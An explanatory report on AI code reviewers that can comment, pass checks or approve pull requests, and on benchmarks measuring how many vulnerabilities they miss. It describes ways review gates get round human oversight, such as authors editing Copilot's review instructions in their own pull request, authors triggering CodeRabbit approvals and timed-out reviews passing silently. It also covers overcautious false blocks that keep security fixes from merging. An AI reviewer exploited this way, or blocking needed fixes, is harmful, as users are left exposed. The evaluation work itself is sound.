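# Security failures of AI code reviewers: approving vulnerable changes and blocking needed fixes

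## What an AI code reviewer decides and how it can be wrong

An AI code reviewer is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text and code) that reads a proposed change to software and returns comments, a verdict or both. Software teams have long had a second programmer read each change before it is merged into the main code, partly to catch vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. AI reviewers now do some of that reading. Since September 2026, GitHub, a widely used site for storing and collaborating on code, has let its own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, give approvals that count towards a merge. Such a reviewer can harm security by letting a vulnerable change through or by holding up a change that repairs a vulnerability.

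### One pull request, from submission to deployment

Suppose a developer adds a search page to an online shop, and her code pastes whatever a visitor types into a query in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can change the query and perhaps read other customers' data. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection and usually fix it with a parameterised query, which treats the search term purely as data. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) gives a similar example in the programming language PHP when describing the checks GitHub offers around a change.

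The developer can run an AI review on her own machine first. If she skips it or it misses the flaw, the flaw is still there when she opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes, with a title and description, that she submits for review before they join the main code. The main part of a pull request is the diff, the lines it adds, removes or alters. Whether a line is dangerous often depends on code outside the diff. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a case in which one AI reviewer warned that the app might crash if it looked up a product that did not exist. Code in another file, outside the diff, already handled missing products, so Copilot had grounds to discard the warning.

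Opening the pull request starts the automated tests, which run the program and check that it behaves as the team expects. A test that searches for "lamp" and gets lamps back will pass on the vulnerable page, because the page works for honest visitors. Security scanners may also run. GitHub's CodeQL builds a model of the code and searches it for vulnerability patterns, though Help Net Security lists PHP among the languages that GitHub covers with a separate AI scanner instead.

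Then reviewers, human or AI, read the change. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists the three decisions a reviewer can submit: comment, approve and request changes. A decision's effect depends on the merge gate, a rule that stops a change from merging until a named check has passed or a reviewer has approved. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes is only informational in a repository (the store of a project's code) without such a rule. Where the rule exists, a request for changes blocks merging until the same reviewer approves the pull request. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, but a repository's owners and administrators can merge without any approval.

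Once the gate opens, somebody merges the change, and deployment puts the new code on the servers that visitors use. Attackers can then reach the search page. A later pull request that replaces the query with a parameterised one would be a security fix, which is a change made to remove a vulnerability. Attackers can keep using the flaw until that fix has passed the gate and been merged and deployed.

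### Four degrees of authority

An AI reviewer that spots a SQL injection can block the change only if the product and the repository's settings give it that authority.

At the weakest setting, the reviewer only leaves comments. Copilot works this way unless an administrator changes the setting. According to GitHub's documentation, its default "Comment" review does not count towards required approvals. Each comment is marked high, medium or low severity, and the author of the change can act on it or close it. The author cannot dispute a comment with Copilot by replying, because Copilot does not see replies.

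A reviewer can also report its result as a check, an automated result that GitHub attaches to a particular version of the change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a reviewer that does this. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, the check "always completes with a neutral conclusion" whatever the reviewer finds, so it never blocks a merge. Several agents examine the change in parallel, a further step tests their candidate findings against the code, and the surviving findings appear as comments marked "Important", "Nit" or "Pre-existing". If the review crashes or runs out of time, the conclusion is still neutral, and Anthropic posts no findings and does not retry.

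GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists "success", "skipped" and "neutral" as the results that satisfy a required check. If a team makes Anthropic's check required, its "neutral" result therefore satisfies the requirement whether the review was clean, reported an "Important" finding of SQL injection or crashed. A person can tell these outcomes apart by opening the check and reading its title and details.

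Blocking checks close that gap. Cursor's *Bugbot*, the manual for an AI reviewer from the maker of the Cursor code editor, describes both settings. By default, Bugbot's check ends neutral when it finds problems, and also when it suffers an internal error. Cursor warns that requiring the check makes sure Bugbot runs but does not block merges on what it finds. Organisations that have the option can switch the check to "failure" when issues remain unresolved. Hacktron, a security company, sells a reviewer whose check fails on serious findings until the team fixes or triages them. Teams can also build a blocking gate on top of Anthropic's neutral check by writing a script that reads the machine-readable count of findings by severity that Anthropic publishes. They have to decide what the script does if the review crashes, since there may then be no count to read.

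A "Request changes" review can block a merge much as a failed check does. CodeRabbit, another vendor, submits one when its Automatic Approvals feature is on and the review finds a blocking issue. The feature also lets CodeRabbit give an approval that counts towards the merge rule, which is the strongest authority of all. CodeRabbit approves once it has reviewed the latest commit (a saved step in the change), the required comment threads are resolved, its other pre-merge checks have passed and the change falls within any risk limit the team has set. The feature is off by default and does not merge the change itself.

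CodeRabbit can approve a pull request without fully reviewing it. If the team's path filters exclude every changed file, CodeRabbit skips the review and can still approve, unless a risk limit is in force. A person can also type a command that makes CodeRabbit approve without a completed review of the latest commit, and by default the pull request's author can use this command on her own change. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a team that wants to keep that protection has to disable the command for authors or require a human review in GitHub's rules.

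### GitHub's change of 1 September 2026

When GitHub introduced the pull request in 2008, a change could not be merged without approval from at least one other developer, according to its 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI*. The article described the pull request as an audit log and a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". GitHub argued that AI could take over the routine scanning, while the developer who merged a change would remain accountable for it.

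GitHub expanded Copilot's role in code review quickly in the summer of 2026, but reversed one change. On 20 July it released Code Quality, which, when enabled, made Copilot review every pull request into a repository's default branch (its main line of code). Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) switched the setting off on 7 August. Later that month, GitHub removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines on the changes Copilot could review. It also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, with a full review for those from Copilot's own coding agent.

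The approval feature followed on 1 September. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes two features that are easy to confuse. The first is an approval assessment, included in every Copilot review, which states whether the pull request looks ready to approve. It has no effect on the merge rule. The second is a real approval, which counts towards the number the repository requires. This feature is off by default, and GitHub released it as a public preview.

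Administrators at three levels control whether Copilot can give a real approval. Enterprise administrators can keep the feature off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation's administrators. Organisation administrators can turn it on or off for all repositories, turn it on for some, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can then turn it on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve. For example, a team could let Copilot approve documentation changes and leave login code to human reviewers.

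If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved a change, GitHub dismisses the approval. This stops an author from getting approval for harmless code and then adding something else. GitHub says it treats human approvals the same way, but dismissing those depends on a repository setting, and GitHub's documentation mentions no such condition for Copilot. Copilot reviews the new commits automatically only if the repository is set to have each push reviewed. Otherwise, someone must request a new review.

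Copilot reads a repository's custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, which GitHub says lets teams test new instructions before merging them. It also lets the author of a pull request edit the instructions for its review in the same pull request. When Copilot could only comment, such an edit could at worst produce poor comments, but with approvals enabled it could influence whether the change merges.

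Copilot's approval does not merge anything, so GitHub has literally kept its 2025 promise that a developer can own the merge button. But the 2025 article also rested accountability on a second developer's consent. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot can now supply it, and an author with permission to merge can do the rest alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article on a German trade site, points out that a rule of "at least one approval" checks the number of approvals, not whether a second person reviewed the change. Many companies have promised customers or auditors review by a second person, and Cornelißen advises them to check the wording of that promise before they turn the feature on. He also quotes GitHub's advice to "supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review", although the feature can satisfy the approval rule without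 one.

GitHub's feature was probably not the first of its kind. CodeRabbit's *Request Changes Workflow* describes an earlier setting that marked CodeRabbit's review as approved once the team had resolved all its comments. The company's current manual treats the setting's name as legacy.

### False approvals and false blocks

A pull request is either sound or vulnerable, and a reviewer that gives a verdict either passes it or blocks it.

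| | Reviewer passes the change | Reviewer blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The change is sound** | Correct pass | False block |
| **The change is vulnerable** | False approval | Correct block |

A false approval occurs when the reviewer passes a change that introduces a vulnerability or fails to close one it was meant to close. The search page with its pasted query is an example of the first kind. An example of the second is a pull request that sets out to repair identical queries on the search page and the page for filtering by price, but repairs only the one on the search page. That change still belongs in the bottom row, even though it makes the code safer.

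A false block occurs when the reviewer stops a sound change. Most false blocks delay a developer's work. A false block on a security fix also leaves the old flaw in use, so the reviewer makes the software less safe by being too cautious.

Research more often uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but with opposite meanings in different papers. Anthropic's documentation uses "false positive" for a finding that turns out to be wrong. The positive result in that case is an alarm, so a false positive can lead to a false block. A paper that treats acceptance of the change as the positive result will use "false positive" for a vulnerable change that was approved. This report uses "false approval" and "false block" from here on because each has only one meaning.

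Many benchmarks score a reviewer's findings, not its verdicts. GitHub's ReviewBench runs reviewers on 219 pull requests from public projects. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), it measures recall, the share of known issues that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are right. The issues include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Neither figure shows how often a reviewer wrongly approves a change. A reviewer that misses one of ten flaws in a change may still correctly block it, while one that misses the only flaw may approve the change.

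### What the table leaves out

A reviewer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose it blocks the search page because the page does not limit the length of search terms, and does not mention the query. The table counts this as a correct block. The developer then adds a limit, the reviewer passes the new version, and the SQL injection is merged. The reviewer's diagnosis, its account of what is wrong, missed the vulnerability. A later section covers how to test for such misses.

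The other omission is a review that ends without a usable verdict. A change stalls when it waits for this reason or because nobody has cleared a false block. Some waiting is normal. Help Net Security gives median review times of about four minutes for Copilot's two lighter settings and 12 minutes for its most thorough one, and Anthropic puts its own average at 20 minutes. A stall has no expected end. In *Allow Bugbot to pass GitHub merge queue*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user described a team that had made Bugbot's check compulsory and also used a merge queue, in which GitHub lines up changes for a last round of checks before merging them. Every run in the queue got stuck waiting for required steps. A second team let changes through only if Bugbot returned "success". In *Why does Cursor Bugbot keep a PR check neutral*, a member of that team asked why a run that had found no new issues still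 ended neutral, and suspected that Bugbot had not marked findings from earlier runs as resolved. That suspicion fits Cursor's manual, which says Bugbot returns "success" only for changes with no unresolved Bugbot comments.

A missing verdict can stall a change or let it through, depending on how the gate handles it. When Anthropic's review times out, it ends with a neutral result and the change passes. CodeRabbit withholds its approval when a review fails or the customer has reached a usage limit, so the change may wait. GitHub's own automation can do either. If a filter on file paths skips an entire workflow (a scripted series of jobs), its required checks stay pending and block the merge, but if a condition inside the workflow skips a single job, that job reports success. A team can therefore accidentally allow or block unreviewed changes through a line of configuration unrelated to the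 AI reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an update of 6 November, reduced one source of missing verdicts by having Copilot retry a failed or timed-out review once.

### Which failure each degree of authority allows

| Authority | False approval | False block | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | Informally, if people take silence or a favourable comment as approval | No, unless the repository requires people to resolve every comment thread | Only if people choose to wait |
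| Check that never blocks | Informally, if people take the satisfied check as approval | No | Only if the gate requires the check and no result arrives |
| Check that blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval that counts | Yes, and it can replace a person's approval | Yes, if the reviewer can request changes or if nobody else will approve | Yes, while the approval is missing or dismissed |

A reviewer that only comments cannot formally pass or block a change, but it can still do damage when it reports nothing. A colleague who sees that Copilot had no comments may read the diff less carefully, or approve it without reading it, and the merge record will show a human approval. Since September, Copilot has also given an explicit opinion in its assessment, which is easier to rely on than the absence of comments.

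An AI reviewer's silence is weak evidence that a change is safe. The reviewer may not have read the file. According to Cornelißen, Copilot skips dependency files, which list the outside packages a program uses and are a common route for attacks. GitHub's November update lists skipped files under "Files not reviewed", but someone has to check that list. The reviewer may also have found a flaw and not reported it. Copilot's cheapest setting, Lite, collects findings from four AI reviewers and publishes only those that enough of them report, so a bug that only one spots can be left out. In GitHub's own tests, as reported by Help Net Security, Lite caught an estimated 57% of issues and the most thorough setting caught 67%. Those figures cover issues of every kind, and the rate for vulnerabilities alone could be higher or lower.

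An AI reviewer that can approve changes but has no power to request them can still delay a fix. If Copilot does not approve a fix, any colleague with the right permissions can approve it instead, and the fix merges. But a team that relies on Copilot for approvals may have nobody available at three in the morning. The fix then waits as it would behind a failed check, even though the settings don't allow Copilot to block it.

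## Measuring how many vulnerabilities get through

A team can measure its AI reviewer's recall on changes already known to be vulnerable, but it cannot count the vulnerabilities missed in daily work because it does not yet know about them. Each test case needs a vulnerable change, the rest of the repository as it stood at the time, and a written description, hidden from the reviewer, of the flaw. The score depends on where the changes came from and how closely a finding must match the flaw to count as a catch.

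### Where the vulnerable changes come from

Earlier research judged models against human reviewers' comments. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, gave seven language models 534 files in which human reviewers had pointed out security defects. The models found more of these defects than static analysers, programs that search code for known patterns. But this kind of test leaves out every flaw the human reviewers missed, and those are the flaws that reach users. Newer test sets start from vulnerabilities discovered after the code was merged.

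The easiest way to build a test case is to reverse a real fix. If the online shop's developers repaired the search page by replacing the pasted query with a parameterised one, the reversed fix is a pull request that replaces the parameterised query with the pasted one. A variant applies a real fix but leaves out one protective part, so that the pull request still looks like a complete repair. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 37 cases by reversal and seven by omission in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. They do not claim that any project ran the resulting code.

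A reversed fix makes the flaw unusually easy to see, because the diff shows a protection being removed and little else. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced 100 vulnerabilities in Python, Java and C++ projects back to the commits that introduced them. Those commits had a median size of 181 lines, compared with 22 for the fixes. A reviewer that notices a deleted safety check in a 22-line diff may well overlook one that was never written in a 181-line diff, so reversed fixes probably overstate recall on ordinary work. Withholding part of a fix is more realistic because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, but the diff still directs the reviewer to the right part of the code.

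Using the original change avoids both problems, but somebody has to find it. Public vulnerability records usually name the fix, not the change that introduced the flaw. The standard tracing method, called SZZ after the three researchers who published it in 2005, looks up which commit last touched the lines that the fix deleted. This cannot work when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing permission check. It also identifies the wrong commit when developers have moved the code. Lu and colleagues describe a flaw in pac4j, a Java security library, that caused it to accept unsigned identity tokens starting in August 2016. A developer moved the faulty code to a new file in 2018, and the fix came in 2021. Two tracing tools identified the 2018 move as the source of the flaw. In a test set built on that result, the reviewer would be expected to find a new flaw in a change that only rearranged old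 code.

AI agents have improved tracing a lot. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, scored methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number of at most 1. On bugs in the Linux kernel, the 2005 method scored 0.54, the best method of 2025 scored 0.64, and their agent scored 0.81. The agent picks short pieces of text from the fix and searches the project's history for them. Vulnerabilities seem harder to trace than ordinary bugs. On cases collected by Lu and colleagues, two existing tools scored only 0.33 and 0.40, and a human annotator and an AI agent chose the same commit in 71 of 100 cases. Someone therefore still has to confirm the introducing change that an agent proposes.

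Even a correctly traced set contains only vulnerabilities that people later found and fixed, which may differ from those still undiscovered. If the code is public, the models' training data may also include the fix or the security report.

An organisation can instead use its own confirmed vulnerabilities, with either the original changes or the repository as it stood before each fix. These cases contain the frameworks and coding habits that the reviewer will face, and a model is less likely to have read about them. But the mix of flaws in the set depends on how the organisation looks for them. When Airbnb built a set this way, authorisation flaws, which let someone do something they should not be allowed to do, were heavily overrepresented. Such sets also tend to be small, and outsiders usually cannot check them.

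### How SecPRBench confirms that a change is vulnerable

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, the largest test of AI reviewers on original changes. The benchmark contains 265 changes from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust: curl, FFmpeg, Firefox, FreeType, OpenSSL, Redis, SQLite, V8 and Wasmtime. All the fixes date from January 2025 to June 2026. The benchmark excludes changes of more than 30 files or 2,000 lines, and the median change touches four files and 173 lines. The reviewer gets the diff, the commit message and the source code, but no web access, project history or hint about the flaw.

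An AI agent traced each flaw to the change that introduced it. To check the agent's answer, the authors built three versions of the program: one from just before the change, one with the change, and one with both the change and the later fix. They ran the same proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, on all three, and only the second version could fail. The first version's result rules out a flaw that was already there, and the third's confirms that the fix removes it. For memory errors, the authors used sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for illegal memory access, and required the reported error to match the known cause.

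Automated checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 cases. People judged the other 48, where running the code could not settle the matter. In one Firefox case, one part of the program could write to a piece of text while another part was reading it. The sanitizer detected nothing, and the evidence came from comparing the source code with the fix.

Seven of the 265 changes are failed repairs that left an existing flaw in place, and approving one also counts as a false approval. In one such repair, a developer tried to fix how SQLite reads zip archives but checked for a 30-byte header where the code needed 46 bytes.

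### How the judge grades a finding

Reviewers describe flaws in free text, so another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, served as a judge. It first reads a reference account of the flaw and writes three to six conditions that distinguish it from similar bugs. It then checks whether any of the reviewer's findings meets those conditions. Finally, it checks whether the flaw is present in the reviewed code.

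The case of Wasmtime, which runs programs in a portable format called WebAssembly, shows how strict this is. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-34946*, developers changed how compiled code refers to tables but forgot to update Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers. The changed code required tables to be numbered one way, but Winch, which was outside the diff, still numbered them another way. As a result, a valid program could crash the host running it. A reviewer gets credit for explaining this mismatch, even without a working attack, but not for a general warning about array bounds at the same call.

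A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with Opus on 96.9% of the 2,143 reports that contained findings. Yang and colleagues also checked 50 verdicts by hand. They agreed with both judges in all 25 cases where the two agreed, and with Opus in 21 of the 25 where the judges differed. They deliberately drew half the sample from disagreements, so these numbers do not give Opus's overall error rate.

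Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models under test, so its judgements could have been biased towards its own results. Switching from the Sonnet judge to the Opus judge changed Opus's result on seven cases, four in its favour and three against, which is little evidence of such bias.

### Recall from 32.5% to 78.1%

Each model ran once on every change, inside a general-purpose coding harness, a program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The table also shows recall on the two largest classes of flaw: memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and logic errors, which make it behave incorrectly in other ways.

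| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Recall on memory-safety flaws | Recall on logic errors | Reports with no findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 8 |
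| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | 53 |

The top four are statistically tied. Grok found 11 more flaws than Opus, but a gap that size could easily be chance, so it isn't a reason to choose Grok over the other three. Each of the top four is clearly ahead of all of the bottom four. The gap is widest on flaws that only one to three of the other models found. The top four caught 48% to 57% of those, while Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna caught 10% to 19%, and MiniMax M3 caught 5%.

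Like GitHub's ReviewBench, SecPRBench scored findings rather than verdicts, so a merge gate using Grok would not necessarily approve the 21.9% of changes whose flaws it missed. Grok missed 58 flaws but returned an empty report on only five of those changes. A gate that blocked on any finding would have passed those five and blocked the other 53 because of other findings. It would also have blocked most of the repaired versions. By the same calculation, a gate using MiniMax M3 would have passed 53 vulnerable changes and blocked another 126 without a correct account of the flaw.

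Yang and colleagues looked for signs that models had done well because they had seen the fixes in training. For five models, they could compare recall on fixes from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. They found no clear difference, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. Sonnet 5's recall after the cutoff could plausibly have been from 22 points lower to 2 points higher.

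### The flaws that every model missed

Adding a second or third model helps less than you would expect from the individual scores. Grok, GPT-6 sol and GLM together found 238 of the 265 flaws (89.8%), so all three missed the other 27. If their misses had been unrelated, all three would have missed only three or four of the same flaws. Adding Opus brought the total to 241, and the four weaker models added one more.

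That left 23 flaws that no model found. If the models had missed flaws independently, the expected number would have been less than one. At least four models reported something on nearly every change containing these flaws, so they had not ignored the changes. The flaws may be hard to find, or the models may have learned the same blind spots from similar training data. Mistakes in the reference accounts or by the judge could also have produced shared misses, and the authors could not separate these causes.

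Thirteen of the 23 were logic errors. On average, the eight models caught 51.5% of logic errors and 73.1% of memory-safety flaws. About a third of the logic errors came from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which was the hardest project. But outside V8, every model still did worse on logic errors, by 4 to 22 percentage points. A team that writes web applications in Python or JavaScript has few memory-safety flaws to find, so the logic-error column is probably the better guide. But the errors in that column come from systems software and may look quite different from a missing permission check in an online shop.

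Flaws that spread over many files were also harder to find. Recall averaged 69.6% when one file was enough to explain the flaw and 38.5% when it took five or more. Recall still fell from 59.0% to 38.6% among changes that touched six or more files, so the size of the change does not fully explain the drop.

### Right file, wrong flaw

The eight models missed a flaw 779 times, and Yang and colleagues sorted these misses by what the model had reported. In 68% of them, the model reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. In 22%, it reported no problems, and in 9%, it reported problems only in other files. In the remaining 1.5%, it never opened a file that held the flaw. Finding the right file is easy in this test because the diff nearly always includes it.

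One example of such a miss is a flaw in curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. The change that introduced it altered nine lines of curl's code for SMB, a protocol for sharing files over a network. After the change, a request stored its file path as a pointer, or memory address, into a buffer that belonged to the connection. When curl released the connection's memory, the request still held the pointer.

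curl's advisory *CVE-2026-3805* (2026) describes the consequences. On a second SMB request to the same host, curl followed the old pointer and measured the length of whatever text was now stored there. If the text was no longer than 1,024 bytes, curl copied it into the outgoing message. This error, called a use after free, could in principle have sent private data to the server. The project rated the flaw medium severity and considered it extremely hard to exploit. Versions 8.13.0 to 8.18.0 contained it.

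All eight models reported something in the right file. Four said the program leaked the buffer, meaning it never released the memory. The three GPT models called the line a logic bug. GLM came close by noticing that the path pointed into memory belonging to the connection, but it concluded that this was a leak and a possible future hazard. The Sonnet judge gave GLM credit but the Opus judge did not, and the authors agreed with Opus when they checked by hand.

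A developer who believed the leak report would add code to release the buffer, and the second request would still follow the old pointer. GLM's report is harder to judge, since a careful developer might have worked out the rest from it. The judge rejected the other reports more clearly. A test that only compared file names would have counted all eight as successes. Yang and colleagues found that scoring by file would also have credited the models with finding the flaw in 74.9% of reviews of the repaired versions, where it no longer existed.

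The 68% figure relies on the judge's verdicts, and the authors did not recheck all of those misses. If the judge was too strict about partly correct explanations, true recall is somewhat higher.

### Two security-focused harnesses

Two harnesses built for security work had opposite effects on recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes for which it finished both reviews.

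Codex Security had lower recall than the same model in the ordinary harness. It missed 31 flaws that the ordinary review had found, mostly because it reported nothing on 21 of those changes, and it found nine that the ordinary review had missed. Its average cost per review was about five times higher, so a more expensive security product does not necessarily catch more.

Defending Code found 31 flaws that direct review with Opus had missed, but it missed 11 that direct review had caught. It caught all ten concurrency flaws, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, while no model in an ordinary harness caught more than six of them. Defending Code also found six of the 23 flaws that all eight models had missed.

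Defending Code caught more vulnerabilities, but it also produced many more findings to read, averaging 8.4 per vulnerable change against 2.5 for direct review, and cost about ten times as much. When it caught any of the six flaws that no model had found in direct review, its report listed between 14 and 32 findings, so a developer who stopped after the first few could easily have missed the one that mattered.

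The two harnesses ran different models with different prompts and budgets, so the results are not evidence that one vendor's product is better than the other's. They show that recall depends on the whole setup, not just the model. A team that tests Opus in one harness and deploys it in another has therefore not measured the recall of the reviewer it uses.

### Airbnb's own vulnerabilities

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested reviewers on vulnerabilities in Airbnb's own code. The cases came from outside researchers rewarded for reporting flaws, security firms hired to attack the company's systems, and Airbnb's own engineers. The study includes only flaws that had been fixed by changing the application's code.

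Any such flaw must exist just before its fix is merged and be gone just after, so the researchers had a language model read the ticket describing each flaw and look for it in both versions of the code. They kept a case only if the model detected the flaw before the fix and not after it. This gave 49 repository states in which a reviewer could search for a known vulnerability.

The check takes less effort than replaying a proof of concept, but it is weaker because the model reads the code without running it. The model may also discard flaws that language models struggle to recognise even when given the ticket, which would make the remaining cases easier than the full set.

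For a test closer to code review, the authors also traced flaws to the pull requests that introduced them. An AI tool proposed candidates and one of the authors checked them, which left 40 pull requests. They excluded flaws that took several pull requests to create, for example where one added vulnerable code behind a switch and another turned the switch on. A reviewer that reads one change at a time may well miss such flaws, because no single change creates the vulnerability, but the test does not measure how often that happens.

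The reviewing agent used the same prompt as Airbnb's live system. GPT-5.5 judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially reduced the known problem. This standard is more practical than SecPRBench's, which requires the agent to identify the root cause. But GPT-5.5 was also one of the three models under test, and its verdicts were not checked against human ones at scale.

| Model | Pull requests (40), original prompt | Pull requests, tuned prompt | Repository states (49), original prompt | Repository states, tuned prompt |
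|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 36.7% | 44.9% |

The best reported results after tuning were 57% on pull requests, for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%), and 69% on repository states, for Sonnet 4.6 (56% to 81%). Sonnet had scored slightly higher before tuning, at 71.4%.

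The tuned scores may reflect overfitting, meaning that the prompt has adapted to the test cases and would do less well on new ones. To improve the prompt, the authors had a model analyze the flaws that the agent had missed, including the tickets that described them. They then tested the new prompt on the same cases, with none held out. They ran only one round of tuning to limit overfitting. GPT-5.5's five-point gain on pull requests comes from finding two more flaws, which could easily be chance, so the untuned 52.5% is the safer estimate.

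The figure for repository states is weak evidence of how a merge gate would perform. Those reviews began from a list of files to inspect, which the paper at one point describes as a list of modified files. If those were the files that the fix later changed, the agent had a strong hint about where to look. The prompt was also different, with worked examples and instructions to search widely.

Unlike the models in SecPRBench, Airbnb's agents usually reported nothing when they missed a flaw. The report was empty for 74% of GPT-5.5's misses and 90% of Opus 4.7's. Opus returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new feature switch.

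The reviewers' instructions probably explain much of the gap between 78.1% and 57.5%. Airbnb told its agent to leave out findings below a confidence of 0.7 and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over raising a false alarm. Yang and colleagues told their reviewers to report each plausible failure and state any uncertainty. They also used newer models and different code, so the gap does not show that Airbnb's vulnerabilities are harder to find.

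In Airbnb's code, all three models repeatedly missed mistakes in business rules, requests that could exhaust a server's resources, outside packages with known vulnerabilities, and data fields that only Airbnb's staff should see. Nothing in the code marks those fields as internal, so a reviewer would have to get that information elsewhere.

### Running the test on a team's own past vulnerabilities

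A team can combine Airbnb's choice of cases with SecPRBench's stricter checks.

1. Collect every confirmed vulnerability from a fixed period, such as the last three years, whose repair changed the team's own code. Taking all of them stops anyone from choosing only the memorable ones. Record how each came to light.
2. Reproduce each flaw on the version just before the fix, and check that it has gone just after. An automated test or proof of concept is best. Where neither is practical, a security engineer can compare the two versions.
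3. Trace the flaw to the pull request that introduced it. An AI agent can suggest candidates, but a person should confirm the choice and, where possible, run the same test on the code from just before that pull request. Keep flaws that needed several pull requests in a separate group and report them separately.
4. Write down what triggers the flaw, which check is missing or wrong, and what an attacker gains. Do this before running the reviewer, so that its answers cannot influence the standard.
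5. Recreate what the reviewer would have seen at the time, including the pull request's title and description. Remove the ticket, the fix and all later history, and block web access.
6. Set some of the cases aside before anyone adjusts the prompt or settings. Tune on the rest and use the reserved cases only for the final measurement.
7. Run the reviewer exactly as the team will deploy it, with the same model, harness and custom instructions. Record its verdict and its findings separately, and count reviews that end without a verdict on their own. If a language model grades the findings, choose one that is not under test and have a person check a sample.

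The team needs more cases if it wants a more precise estimate of recall. If a reviewer finds a share *p* of *n* flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its recall extends roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. The table gives the intervals for a measured recall of 70%, using the Wilson method, which works better on small samples.

| Reserved test cases | Flaws found | 95% interval for recall |
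|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 40 | 28 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

A test with 40 cases can show that a reviewer misses most flaws, but it is too small to distinguish a reviewer that catches 60% from one that catches 75%. Using about 100 cases reduces the uncertainty to around nine percentage points either way, which is a reasonable target for a decision about a merge gate. Reducing it below five points takes more than 300 cases. Running the same 40 cases three times shows how much the reviewer's answers vary, but it does not give the precision of 120 different cases.

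Comparing two reviewers can take fewer cases if both review the same ones. The comparison depends only on the flaws that one reviewer finds and the other misses. If the first reviewer finds six flaws that the second misses, and the second finds none that the first misses, the result is unlikely to be chance, since two equally good reviewers would produce one that lopsided about 3% of the time. In SecPRBench, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, while GPT-5.6 sol found only four that GPT-6 sol missed, so GPT-6 sol is almost certainly better at finding flaws in that code.

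Many teams will not have 100 past vulnerabilities. They can add reversed fixes from their own history, as long as they report those results separately and expect them to look better than results from real reviews. Even a reviewer that finds all 40 flaws in a test could still be missing about 7% of similar ones.

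## Checking that a block names the real vulnerability

In the search page example, the reviewer blocked the change because of the length of search terms, so the developer added a limit and the SQL injection passed review. The same thing can happen whenever a reviewer blocks a change but misidentifies the vulnerability.

The second review may be less likely than the first to find the vulnerability. By default, CodeRabbit focuses on commits added since its last review and does not analyse unchanged code again, which now includes the vulnerable lines. If Automatic Approvals is on, CodeRabbit can then approve the change with the vulnerability still in it. The record will show a block, a repair and an approval, just as it would if the vulnerability had been fixed.

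Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Chen and colleagues measured how often blocks come with the wrong diagnosis, but they did not send repaired changes back for a second review. Some of those repairs might have removed the real flaw by luck, and a second review might have caught some of the flaws that remained.

### A block over the wrong problem

One case comes from an automation platform that runs AI agents. An agent can pause until a person decides whether it may go ahead, and the platform saves the paused run as a checkpoint. A pull request added a way to resume a paused run. The user's request to resume includes the project in the URL and a run identifier in the body.

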